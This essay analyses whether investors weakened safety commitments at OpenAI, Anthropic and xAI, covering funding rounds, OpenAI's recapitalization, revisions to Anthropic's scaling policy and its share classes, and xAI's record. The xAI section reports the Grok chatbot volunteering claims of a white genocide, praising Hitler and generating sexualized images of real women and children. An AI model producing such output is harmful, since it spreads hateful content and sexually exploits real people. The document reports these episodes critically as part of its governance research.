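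The round closed in October at $6.6 billion. Krystal Hu of Reuters reported that the investors, including Thrive, Khosla, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX, received convertible notes. Computing's *OpenAI's record funding round comes with strings attached* says they could withdraw their money if OpenAI failed to become a fully for-profit company. Silicon UK's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Raises $6.6bn In Funding* adds that OpenAI had two years to make the change and that investors could renegotiate the price instead. Repaying them would have cost OpenAI more than its expected loss for 2024.

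It is less clear who proposed the condition. Reuters described the new structure as a change OpenAI was willing to make to attract investors, and Altman stood to gain shares from it. OpenAI probably also had enough bargaining power to refuse a term it didn't want, since it reportedly asked the same investors not to fund five of its rivals. Most likely, both sides wanted conventional shares, and the investors made sure that OpenAI followed through.

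In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan for a public benefit corporation to run its business. The nonprofit would own a large stake in the corporation but not control it, and would do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that donations and investment with capped returns could not pay for AGI.

SoftBank then agreed to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The largest private funding deal until then was a $14 billion round for the Chinese payments company Ant Group, according to NBC Miami. Part of SoftBank's investment depended on a restructuring, which Fried and Reiter describe as replacing the capped-profit company with a for-profit company that had no cap. Accounts differ on how much. *Half of OpenAI's Pending $40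 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*, published by PYMNTS, follows the Wall Street Journal in putting the amount at $20 billion, while CNBC reported that failure to restructure would cut the round by $10 billion.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the plan because they supervise charities incorporated or operating in their states. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says both attorneys general prompted the change.

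TechInformed reports that SoftBank still sent the last $22.5 billion on December 26, 2025, two months after OpenAI completed the revised plan. SoftBank therefore seems to have cared a lot about getting uncapped, conventional shares and much less about who appointed the directors. If so, investors' demands explain why OpenAI removed the cap but not why it tried to end the nonprofit's control, which its leaders may have wanted to do for their own reasons.

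SoftBank may also have gone ahead because the investment was so profitable, even if it disliked the nonprofit's powers. It had agreed to invest at a valuation of $300 billion, and by late 2025 OpenAI employees were selling shares at a valuation of $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At that price, $22.5 billion bought shares worth about $37 billion, a gain SoftBank would have lost by walking away.

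### What the nonprofit kept and lost

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, Microsoft 27 percent, and other investors and employees 47 percent. All hold the same kind of ordinary stock.

The attorneys general attached 20 conditions, which California Attorney General (2025) sets out in a memorandum signed by OpenAI. The most important for safety are these:

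- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
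- The company must publish a yearly report on its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition that had urged the attorneys general to block the original plan, compares the outcome with what came before:

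| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the whole company | None | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to those powers |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |

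OpenAI argues in its defense that the nonprofit kept control and became rich. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, promised in September that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). In October he put the stake at about $130 billion and called the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). The Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

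Mowshowitz is far less impressed in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He argues that the nonprofit previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and compares the deal to a mugger agreeing to take only half your money. He accepts that the original plan would have been much worse.

The disagreement is mostly about how rich OpenAI will become. Under the old rules the nonprofit got whatever was left after investors reached their caps, and now it gets 26 percent of everything. Ignoring its small earlier stake and its right to more shares, the old deal pays better if:

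total profits − total of all caps > 0.26 × total profits

That is true once profits exceed about 1.35 times the total of the caps. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI distributed $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $200 billion under the old rules and $312 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI distributed $3 trillion, the nonprofit would get $2 trillion under the old rules and $780 billion under the new ones. The new deal is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely very successful, but worse if AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, which is the case the cap was meant for. OpenAI hasn't published the caps, so outsiders can't calculate the dollar threshold.

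The right to more shares reduces this loss by an unknown amount. The Foundation receives extra shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed over caution. But OpenAI says the number of shares depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so a delay of a few months in 2026 should hardly affect it, while a catastrophe would affect it a lot.

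The nonprofit's control is harder to value. Robert Weissman, who leads the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman is an obvious counterexample, but its reversal also supports his point. A more practical problem is that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. As company directors, they must balance profit against the mission on any question outside safety and security, and lobbying against an AI safety bill may be such a question.

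Holders of two-thirds of the non-Foundation votes can also remove up to a third of the directors in a year. Not For Private Gain describes this as a way to punish directors who take the mission too seriously. Fried and Reiter think it would have little effect because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. On the October 2025 figures, Microsoft held more than a third of the non-Foundation shares (27 of the 74 percent). If votes follow shares, nobody could have used this power without Microsoft's support.

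Two public officials with legal authority over OpenAI as a charity partly reversed the erosion, and investors had nothing to do with it. The officials secured more for the mission than any of OpenAI's donors had, including Musk, whose lawsuit failed. They had leverage because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so they would have much less over a lab that started as an ordinary company.

### New money and a planned listing

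In early 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, with Amazon pledging $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each (Bloomberg). By then OpenAI no longer capped investors' returns. Part of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI listing on the stock market or reaching a technological milestone, and SoftBank's payments could come sooner if OpenAI listed, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*.

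SoftBank may want OpenAI to list its shares sooner than most investors do. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) says that the company borrowed the entire $10 billion it paid in July. A listing would let it sell some shares and repay such loans. The listing planned for 2027 could raise at least $60 billion, according to reports in December 2025.

There is no public sign that the 2026 investors asked OpenAI to change its mission or safety rules. They did give OpenAI a reason to go public quickly, and a company preparing to go public wants to grow sales and avoid scandal. An investor who expects to sell within a year may therefore support careful product testing but oppose a long delay.

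### Changes in OpenAI's safety conduct

Safety conduct did change during these years, sometimes for the better.

| Date | Change | Nearest funding event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people | Sale of employees' shares, three months earlier |
| September 2024 | Nonprofit's board gives the Safety and Security Committee its powers over releases | $6.6 billion round, about two weeks later |
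| October 2024 | OpenAI closes its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for advanced AI | $6.6 billion round, three weeks earlier |
| April 2025 | Revised testing policy lets OpenAI relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | SoftBank agreement, two weeks earlier |
| October 2025 | Company's directors must ignore profit on safety issues | Recapitalization, same day |

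All three changes for the worse came soon after OpenAI or its employees raised money, but OpenAI also strengthened its oversight when investor pressure should have been near its height. The Safety and Security Committee received its powers on September 15, 2024, one day after Reuters reported the investors' conditions for the new round. Leaving out that change would make the case for erosion look stronger than it is.

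The changes for the worse also have other explanations. The Superalignment team closed after both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Sutskever had been on the losing side of the fight over Altman. Leike said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and his team had reportedly struggled to get enough computing time. ChatGPT ran on the same chips, so demand from its users would have left the team with less computing time whoever owned OpenAI, although managers who need to impress investors have an extra reason to serve customers first.

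This is the strongest of the three cases for erosion, because Leike saw the decisions from the inside and named commercial products as the cause. The Decoder also describes the departures as a protest against OpenAI's commercial focus. But Leike's complaint was about products, which OpenAI's own managers had chosen to make.

OpenAI cited its rivals as the reason for the new exception in its revised testing policy of April 2025. Google DeepMind had made a similar point two months earlier, when it wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. DeepMind made a similar change even though it belongs to one of the richest companies in the world and doesn't depend on outside funding rounds, so competition is a better explanation than investors.

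The reported terms of the 2024 and 2025 rounds concern the legal structure, the profit cap and the price, and none mentions a safety team or a testing policy. Evidence that investors caused the other changes would have to come from emails, board minutes or a manager who says that a safety measure had to be dropped before a round could close.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by doing something harmful. Suppose a shareholder would feel the harm as a loss of $20 a share, and the bidder offers $5 a share above the market price. She would refuse if her decision alone determined the outcome. But if it has only a one in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome, she weighs the $5 gain against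 an expected loss of a fifth of a cent, and she sells. Directors who foresee this adopt the harmful policy themselves to keep control.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts this theory to private labs, which don't have many small shareholders. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against ordinary investors and then gave large stakes to "superstakeholders" they couldn't do without, including researchers who can leave for a rival and cloud companies that supply computing power. These groups want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple the lab if they don't get their way. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, both groups wanted him back. He returned within five days, and most of the board was replaced.

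The chapter suggests paying employees more shares if the lab meets safety targets and avoids accidents. It notes, however, that someone would have to measure safety, and that a three-year bonus can't reflect a danger that appears after ten years. It also discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Few investors would provide as much money as a frontier lab needs on these terms.

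The theory explains the 2023 crisis well, but it was written with that crisis in mind, and the chapter's account of what happened is explicitly speculative. Employees with valuable shares don't always push for profit. At least eleven people left OpenAI for Anthropic in the years around its founding, and others resigned over safety in 2024. These departures may speed up the drift at OpenAI, because those who stay are on average less worried about safety.

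Fried and Reiter make nearly the opposite argument. They think a mission's guardians may harm both investors and the mission by doing too much, whereas the usual fear is that they will do too little. Their examples are OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors tried to end sales in Israel, and the parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream there indefinitely. OpenAI's directors tried to remove a chief executive they distrusted, but he stayed and most of them lost their seats.

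In both arguments, the directors lost because they had only legal power. Fried and Reiter blame the directors for starting a fight they couldn't win, while the Harvard chapter blames a structure that left them without allies. But Fried and Reiter give too little weight to the alternative. If the directors were right about Altman, doing nothing would also have hurt the mission, but less visibly.

The 2025 settlement is evidence against the strongest form of the theory, in which drift is inevitable. OpenAI's employees and investors mostly supported its attempt to end the nonprofit's control, but two attorneys general stopped it. Drift seems likely when no one outside the company defends its mission, but much less certain otherwise.

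### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful second test because the company has revised it several times and explained each major change. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, and within a week Amazon announced its first investment in the company, of up to $4 billion. Talks must have been well under way when the policy came out, but Anthropic still promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

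In October 2024 Anthropic made its testing rules more flexible, allowing six months between some rounds of tests instead of three. It said a year of experience had shown the original rules to be too rigid, and admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. This looks like an honest revision, since the company published an embarrassing detail it could have withheld. Amazon invested another $4 billion the following month, so an advocate of the erosion theory could also call the revision preparation for a funding round.

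In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered some of the most capable insiders who might steal a model. Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied the standard. The release explains the timing much better than the nearest large funding rounds, which came two months earlier and four months later. It is a bad sign about the promise that Anthropic weakened it just as it was about to become binding, but this is little evidence about investors.

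The February 2026 revision is the most serious because it dropped the pause. Anthropic announced it 12 days after its $30 billion Series G. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, because the least careful would set the pace. It also said that a company could not achieve some of the old policy's strongest safeguards alone. In place of the pause, it promised regular public reports on the risks from its models.

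The timing of a policy revision at Anthropic is almost no evidence that investors influenced it, because the company is nearly always raising money. From September 2023 to May 2026, 32 of the 33 months (all but July 2024) fell within three months of an announcement or large payment from an investor. A revision would therefore be likely to fall close to a funding round even if investors had no influence.

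Anthropic says it dropped the pause in response to rivals, and similar statements from OpenAI and DeepMind in 2025 make this credible. But the influence of rivals is hard to separate from that of investors, because a lab that paused for a year would fall behind, and investors would then be reluctant to pay for the computing power it needed to catch up. Anthropic's managers didn't need an investor to tell them this. They could have dropped the pause out of concern for the world, the next funding round, or both, and they would have given the same public explanation.

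Erosion theory predicts that Anthropic would give up its most expensive commitments first. The commitment to pause was potentially the most expensive, so dropping it fits the prediction. Anthropic's refusal that same month to drop its limits on military use fits less well, because it lost the company the US government's business. One difference is that the refusal lost Anthropic a known set of contracts, whereas a pause could have left it behind the frontier. Investors can tolerate losing contracts fairly easily if the rest of the business is growing fast.

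## Indifference: xAI's investors and its safety record

Investors are indifferent to safety if they neither chose a lab for its safety mission nor pressed it to behave better or worse. For example, a fund is indifferent if it learns from the news that a lab has dropped a safety test and still makes its next payment. It would be erosion if the fund had told the lab to drop the test, or if the lab had dropped it because it expected investors to demand that.

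Indifferent investors still matter because they fund whatever the managers want to do, but other indifferent investors would have funded the same conduct. xAI is the best of the three labs for testing this explanation because its Grok chatbot caused several public scandals while the company was raising money.

### From startup to part of SpaceX

Musk set up xAI in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI, where he had stopped his donations and failed to get control. He said the new company would try to understand the universe, and argued that a sufficiently curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. xAI followed OpenAI and Anthropic in choosing an unusual legal form (Peterson, *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*). Its official purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to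 The Decoder. This is much vaguer than Anthropic's promise and doesn't mention AI.

xAI planned to raise at least $1 billion in its first year. Musk also promised a quarter of the company to the shareholders of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, many of whom had helped him buy it. They had backed Musk before xAI existed, so their stakes in xAI are little evidence of what they thought of AI.

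| Date | Event | Value put on xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | $6 billion from Valor Equity Partners, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity and others | $24 billion |
| December 2024 | $6 billion, with Nvidia, AMD and Gulf state funds joining | About $50 billion |
| March 2025 | xAI takes over X | $80 billion, plus $33 billion for X |
| July 2025 | $10 billion, half of it debt | Not announced |
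| January 2026 | $20 billion from Valor, Fidelity, Nvidia, Cisco, Gulf state funds and others | About $230 billion, including X |
| February 2026 | SpaceX takes over xAI | $250 billion, including X |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists on the Nasdaq | Not valued separately |

Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia also backed Safe Superintelligence, a lab whose attitude to safety is very different from xAI's. A firm that funds both is probably not choosing labs by their safety conduct.

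xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024, the month of its first $6 billion round, according to the Nevada records that MediaPost cites. The timing suggests erosion, but there is no public sign that an investor asked for the change. Anthropic has raised far more money as a public benefit corporation, so investors plainly don't insist on an ordinary company. Musk may simply have wanted to be rid of a duty that xAI wasn't carrying out anyway.

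Investors in the January 2026 round included Qatar's sovereign fund, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Nvidia, which had planned to invest up to $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). xAI did not disclose how much of the $20 billion was debt (Silberling, 2026, *xAI says it raised $20B in Series E funding*). Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX* lists Humain, an affiliate of Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, among SpaceX's large backers before the listing. Anthropic's founders had refused to let Saudi Arabia buy its shares two years earlier, but xAI has no record of a similar refusal.

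Musk kept control throughout. The split of votes at xAI in its first two years isn't public, but SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both mergers as deals between companies "under common control", meaning that Musk already controlled the buyer and the seller each time. The prices in those deals are therefore poor evidence of what outsiders thought xAI was worth.

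Just before the listing, Musk had 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes. SpaceX then raised $75 billion by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). The sale reduced his share of the vote by less than three percentage points. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chairman or chief executive, and he owns about 94 percent of those shares.

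### The scandals and the money that followed

xAI was one of 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a plan for managing severe risks from their models. The deadline was the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month which covered only future models, and promised a final version within three months. It missed that second deadline and published the final version in August.

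In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed genocide of white South Africans in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Two months later Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report its main rivals usually publish at launch. xAI published one six weeks later.

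The worst scandal began in late December 2025, when X users got Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Ireland's data protection authority began its own large inquiry in February.

| Safety event | Next funding event | Visible effect on the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
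| Missed deadline and South Africa posts, May 2025 | $10 billion, July 2025 | None |
| Hitler posts and late safety report, July 2025 | $20 billion, January 2026 | None: xAI had aimed for $15 billion |
| Sexualized images, from December 2025 | SpaceX merger in February 2026, listing in June | None in the merger; the listing had more demand than shares |
| Former engineer's safety lawsuit, June 2026 | SpaceX listing, three days later | None: shares rose 19 percent on the first day |

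No investor named in these rounds is known to have publicly objected to Grok, withheld money over it or asked for a safety condition, but some rows are better evidence than others.

The $20 billion round is weaker evidence of investors' indifference than its timing suggests. xAI announced it on January 6, during the outcry over the images, and *Elon Musk’s xAI announces it has raised $20bn amid backlash* reports the two together. But the deal had been in the works for months, and the scandal was only about two weeks old. Most of the investors had probably agreed to pay before it started, and backing out of a signed deal is much harder than declining to sign one.

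The Hitler posts are a fairer test, because they had been front-page news and investors had six months to think about them before the January round closed. Investors still put in $5 billion more than xAI had aimed for. The valuation was probably above the proposed $230 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round*. The proposed figure was itself about twice the $113 billion at which Musk had combined xAI and X in March 2025.

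xAI's rising valuation doesn't prove that the scandals had no effect on it, since investors were paying more for almost every AI company. Anthropic's valuation rose about sixfold between March 2025 and February 2026. Sales explain xAI's smaller rise better than a penalty for Grok's behavior does. The part of SpaceX that contains xAI and X had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). By May, Anthropic's sales were running at about 14 times that rate.

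The lawsuit had even less time to affect the listing. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. According to 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report, he says he complained repeatedly that xAI wasn't making safety a priority, and worried that Grok could spread information about weapons of mass destruction. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, Kim warned xAI's managers, but investors may not have known about his warnings until three days before the shares began trading.

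### What investors did complain about

Some investors did object to Musk's plans for the SpaceX listing. In May 2026 the heads of three large public pension systems, with more than $1 trillion between them, wrote to him asking for equal votes per share, or an end to unequal voting rights within seven years (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*). They also asked for a board with an independent majority, a chief executive whom others could remove, and a vote for outside shareholders on deals with Musk's other companies.

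The letter doesn't mention Grok. It does mention lawsuits over SpaceX's effect on the environment and the safety of Tesla's Autopilot, so the writers evidently thought that harm to the public was relevant. Their subject was the rules for running the company, and shareholders with real votes could have raised Grok later. Still, the writers passed up an easy chance to name the most notorious product in the group.

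Musk never answered the letter, Levine told Bloomberg (2026), and the offering was oversubscribed days before it priced.

AkademikerPension, a Danish fund with about $25 billion, went further. It refused to buy SpaceX shares and barred its outside managers from buying them, according to European Pensions' *Denmark’s AkademikerPension excludes SpaceX ahead of Nasdaq debut*. The Next Web's *A Danish pension fund has blacklisted SpaceX, calling it grossly overvalued* reports that the fund objected to Musk's control and to the price. The fund thought SpaceX could not be worth more than $1 trillion, while the target was $1.8 trillion. Better behavior from xAI's chatbot would not have resolved either objection.

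SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, came closest to complaining about xAI itself. After the listing, it told the US securities regulator that SpaceX had failed to disclose that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026. It also cited a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group owned no SpaceX shares, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). It worried that xAI might be worth less than SpaceX's accounts implied. Losing so many co-founders can also be bad for safety, but the group didn't argue that.

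Landymore (2026) reports in *Short Sellers Are Having a Field Day Betting Against SpaceX* that by mid-July SpaceX's shares were slipping and traders betting on a fall had paper profits in the billions. Nothing connects the slide to Grok. Shares in a company that lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and was worth about $2.1 trillion after its first day of trading could easily fall for ordinary reasons.

Investors may also have calculated that Grok didn't matter much financially. By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, and *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* notes that only some of this might relate to the images. Even the whole sum was about 0.03 percent of SpaceX's value after its first day of trading. The larger risk was that governments would ban Grok. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported in April that SpaceX had warned in a draft of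 its prospectus that xAI could lose access to some markets. But most of SpaceX's value came from rockets and satellites, so a ban on Grok in a few countries would hardly have worried shareholders.

### What changed xAI's practice

xAI's conduct did improve in places, usually after public embarrassment or pressure from governments. After the South Africa posts it began publishing Grok's standing instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring of its answers. That monitoring evidently didn't prevent the Hitler posts in July.

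xAI published its final risk plan and its Grok 4 safety report in August 2025. Researchers at rival labs had publicly criticized the company for releasing the model without a report. xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the EU's legal duties for such models had taken effect that month. Either the criticism or the EU rules could explain the timing. The investors who had provided $10 billion in July aren't known to have asked for the documents.

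The clearest case is the image scandal. In January 2026 xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The change took about a week, during which two countries cut off access and Britain opened its investigation. The investors had just put in $20 billion and had no remaining payment they could threaten to withhold.

When SpaceX went public, it offered Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode. Its prospectus described them as giving users more flexibility, but also acknowledged that they raise the risk of exploitative images, lawsuits and lost markets. Securities law requires companies to disclose such serious risks to shareholders. Investors bought the shares despite the warning, and SpaceX planned to spend part of their money on more AI computing capacity.

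In September 2026 the company launched Grok 4.7, which included safety upgrades, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). SpaceX had public shareholders by then, but it also faced regulators and plaintiffs on several continents, and it isn't clear that any of them prompted the changes.

### Tolerance or powerlessness

The investors may have stayed silent because they tolerated xAI's conduct, or because Musk's control left them with nothing useful to do. In the second case, their silence is not evidence of what they wanted.

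There is a strong case that investors are powerless once they own the shares. A SpaceX shareholder needs 3 percent of the company to sue its directors on the company's behalf. That stake was worth about $63 billion at the first day's closing price, roughly 6 percent of all the assets the three pension systems managed. To put a proposal to a vote, shareholders must have held 3 percent for six months and must canvass the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. US rules have long let people with a few thousand dollars of stock put proposals to a vote at other companies. Even then, a proposal about Grok would fail unless Musk voted for it.

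The pension funds thought that probably only Musk could meet the threshold for a lawsuit. Going by the prospectus's figures, Valor apparently could too, because funds it runs held about 4 percent of all SpaceX shares. Valor is the outside investor best placed to sue, but it has unusually good reasons not to. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, is an old friend of Musk's and sits on SpaceX's board in a seat that Musk can take away. Valor also leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total.

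Investors' lack of power is a much less convincing explanation for why they bought in the first place. Fidelity and Qatar chose to invest in January 2026, and the Danish fund showed that an institution could refuse. Investors can also set conditions without having votes, as SoftBank did at OpenAI.

If one fund had asked xAI to publish a safety test, xAI would probably have refused. Investors offered $5 billion more than xAI had planned to raise, so Musk could have replaced any investor who made demands with one who set no conditions. The willingness of so many investors to accept those terms is evidence that at least most of them tolerated xAI's safety record.

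xAI's investors were also an unusual group. Axios wrote that the listing depended on investors' "servility to Musk" as well as their hopes for growth. Anyone who distrusted him had probably stayed away since 2023, so those who did invest were the least likely to mind a Grok scandal. This selection for loyalty to a founder could produce the same silence even if many investors elsewhere cared about safety.

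So tolerance better explains the behavior of those who chose to buy in January and June 2026. The silence of earlier minority shareholders is much weaker evidence of tolerance, because they had few ways to act. Index funds buy every large listed company automatically, so they can't express a view by refusing to buy.

Private documents could settle more of this. If a draft contract showed that a fund asked for a safety condition and xAI struck it out, that would suggest the fund lacked the power to insist. An internal memo dismissing the Hitler posts as irrelevant to the return would suggest that the investor tolerated them. Board minutes might also help, because six of SpaceX's eight directors at the listing came from investment firms or from Google, another shareholder, and could have raised Grok with Musk privately. Some of xAI's investors also own shares in Anthropic, so it would be useful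 to know whether they asked one lab for safety terms and not the other.

A new Grok scandal may barely move SpaceX's share price, even if investors think it hurts xAI. Traders can now sell SpaceX within minutes, but xAI made up only a fifth of the combined company's value at the merger. If it were still a fifth, a scandal that destroyed 5 percent of xAI's value would lower SpaceX's share price by about 1 percent, which would be easy to miss in a stock that rose 19 percent on its first day.

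## Insulation: taking investors' money without giving them votes

A company is insulated from its investors when it takes their money without giving them a say in its decisions. SpaceX's other shareholders could do little about Grok, whatever they thought of it, because Musk controlled the company. Anthropic went public five months later with rules that also stop outside shareholders from winning a vote, but the stated purpose of those rules was to protect a safety mission.

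If insulation works, investors can't use votes to hold Anthropic to its mission or to weaken that mission. The company could then replace all its shareholders without changing how it behaves.

### The listing and the five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a public offering at $83 a share. The banks that ran the sale used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC together bought about $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price. All seven sell chips or computing power, so they have other ways to influence an AI lab.

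In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its structure "novel" and divides its stock into five classes:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
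| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | No |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer, so the buyer gets votes that the seller didn't have. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund that can give to nonprofits or support the mission in other ways. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

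The founders have far more votes than their ownership would give them. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake was worth around $20 billion at the offer price, and the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2 percent, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1 percent of the general vote. Anthropic can also sell any amount of new stock without reducing that percentage.

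The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't change the result of a shareholder vote or a board election.

### Who makes the main decisions

The trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, although one of those four seats needs additional approval (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The founders' company can fill the other three seats because it holds 50.1 percent, more than all the other shareholders combined.

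Ordinary shareholders can decide an election only if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote. The Class F votes then follow the split among the Class A votes, so a candidate with 60 percent of the Class A vote would get 60 percent of the total and win.

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors themselves, but changing the board would take them longer. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, so shareholders could replace only some of them each year. The trust would still choose the majority. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

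It is less clear who can change the trust's own powers. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This may be one reason for the Class E shares, whose holders vote only on "specified protections" (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

Employees are an odd choice to guard against financial pressure, since many own a lot of stock. OpenAI's employees sided with Altman and the investors in 2023, when a planned sale of their shares was at risk. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than OpenAI's did. But the company keeps hiring, and people who join a trillion-dollar company may have different priorities from those who joined a 40-person research lab.

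Outside investors find it hard even to make the trust follow its own rules. Under the trust agreement, Sharma explains, a shareholder or group can enforce the terms only after holding at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must stay above 10 percent throughout the lawsuit. If about a third of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares carry no vote, the threshold is about 1.1 billion shares. That is nearly as many as the company sold in its public offering, and they would have cost about $90 billion at the offer price. The voting trustees, the company and the founders can each go to court without meeting this threshold.

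Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger, so either the four directors elected by the trust or the founders can block a sale of the company. Other shareholders can't force a sale, even at twice the market price. Someone who bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, would still have only 49.9 percent of the general vote.

The charter in force shortly before the listing also entitled the trust to a warning about some deals. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, mentions two examples, the transfer of a majority of the shares and the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then ask its directors to intervene.

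The decision to delay a model is mostly up to management. Before each release, an internal team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers, and Anthropic may respond by delaying the release, restricting access or withholding the model. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the assessment of a model's risks is adequate and whether to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger its rivals already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

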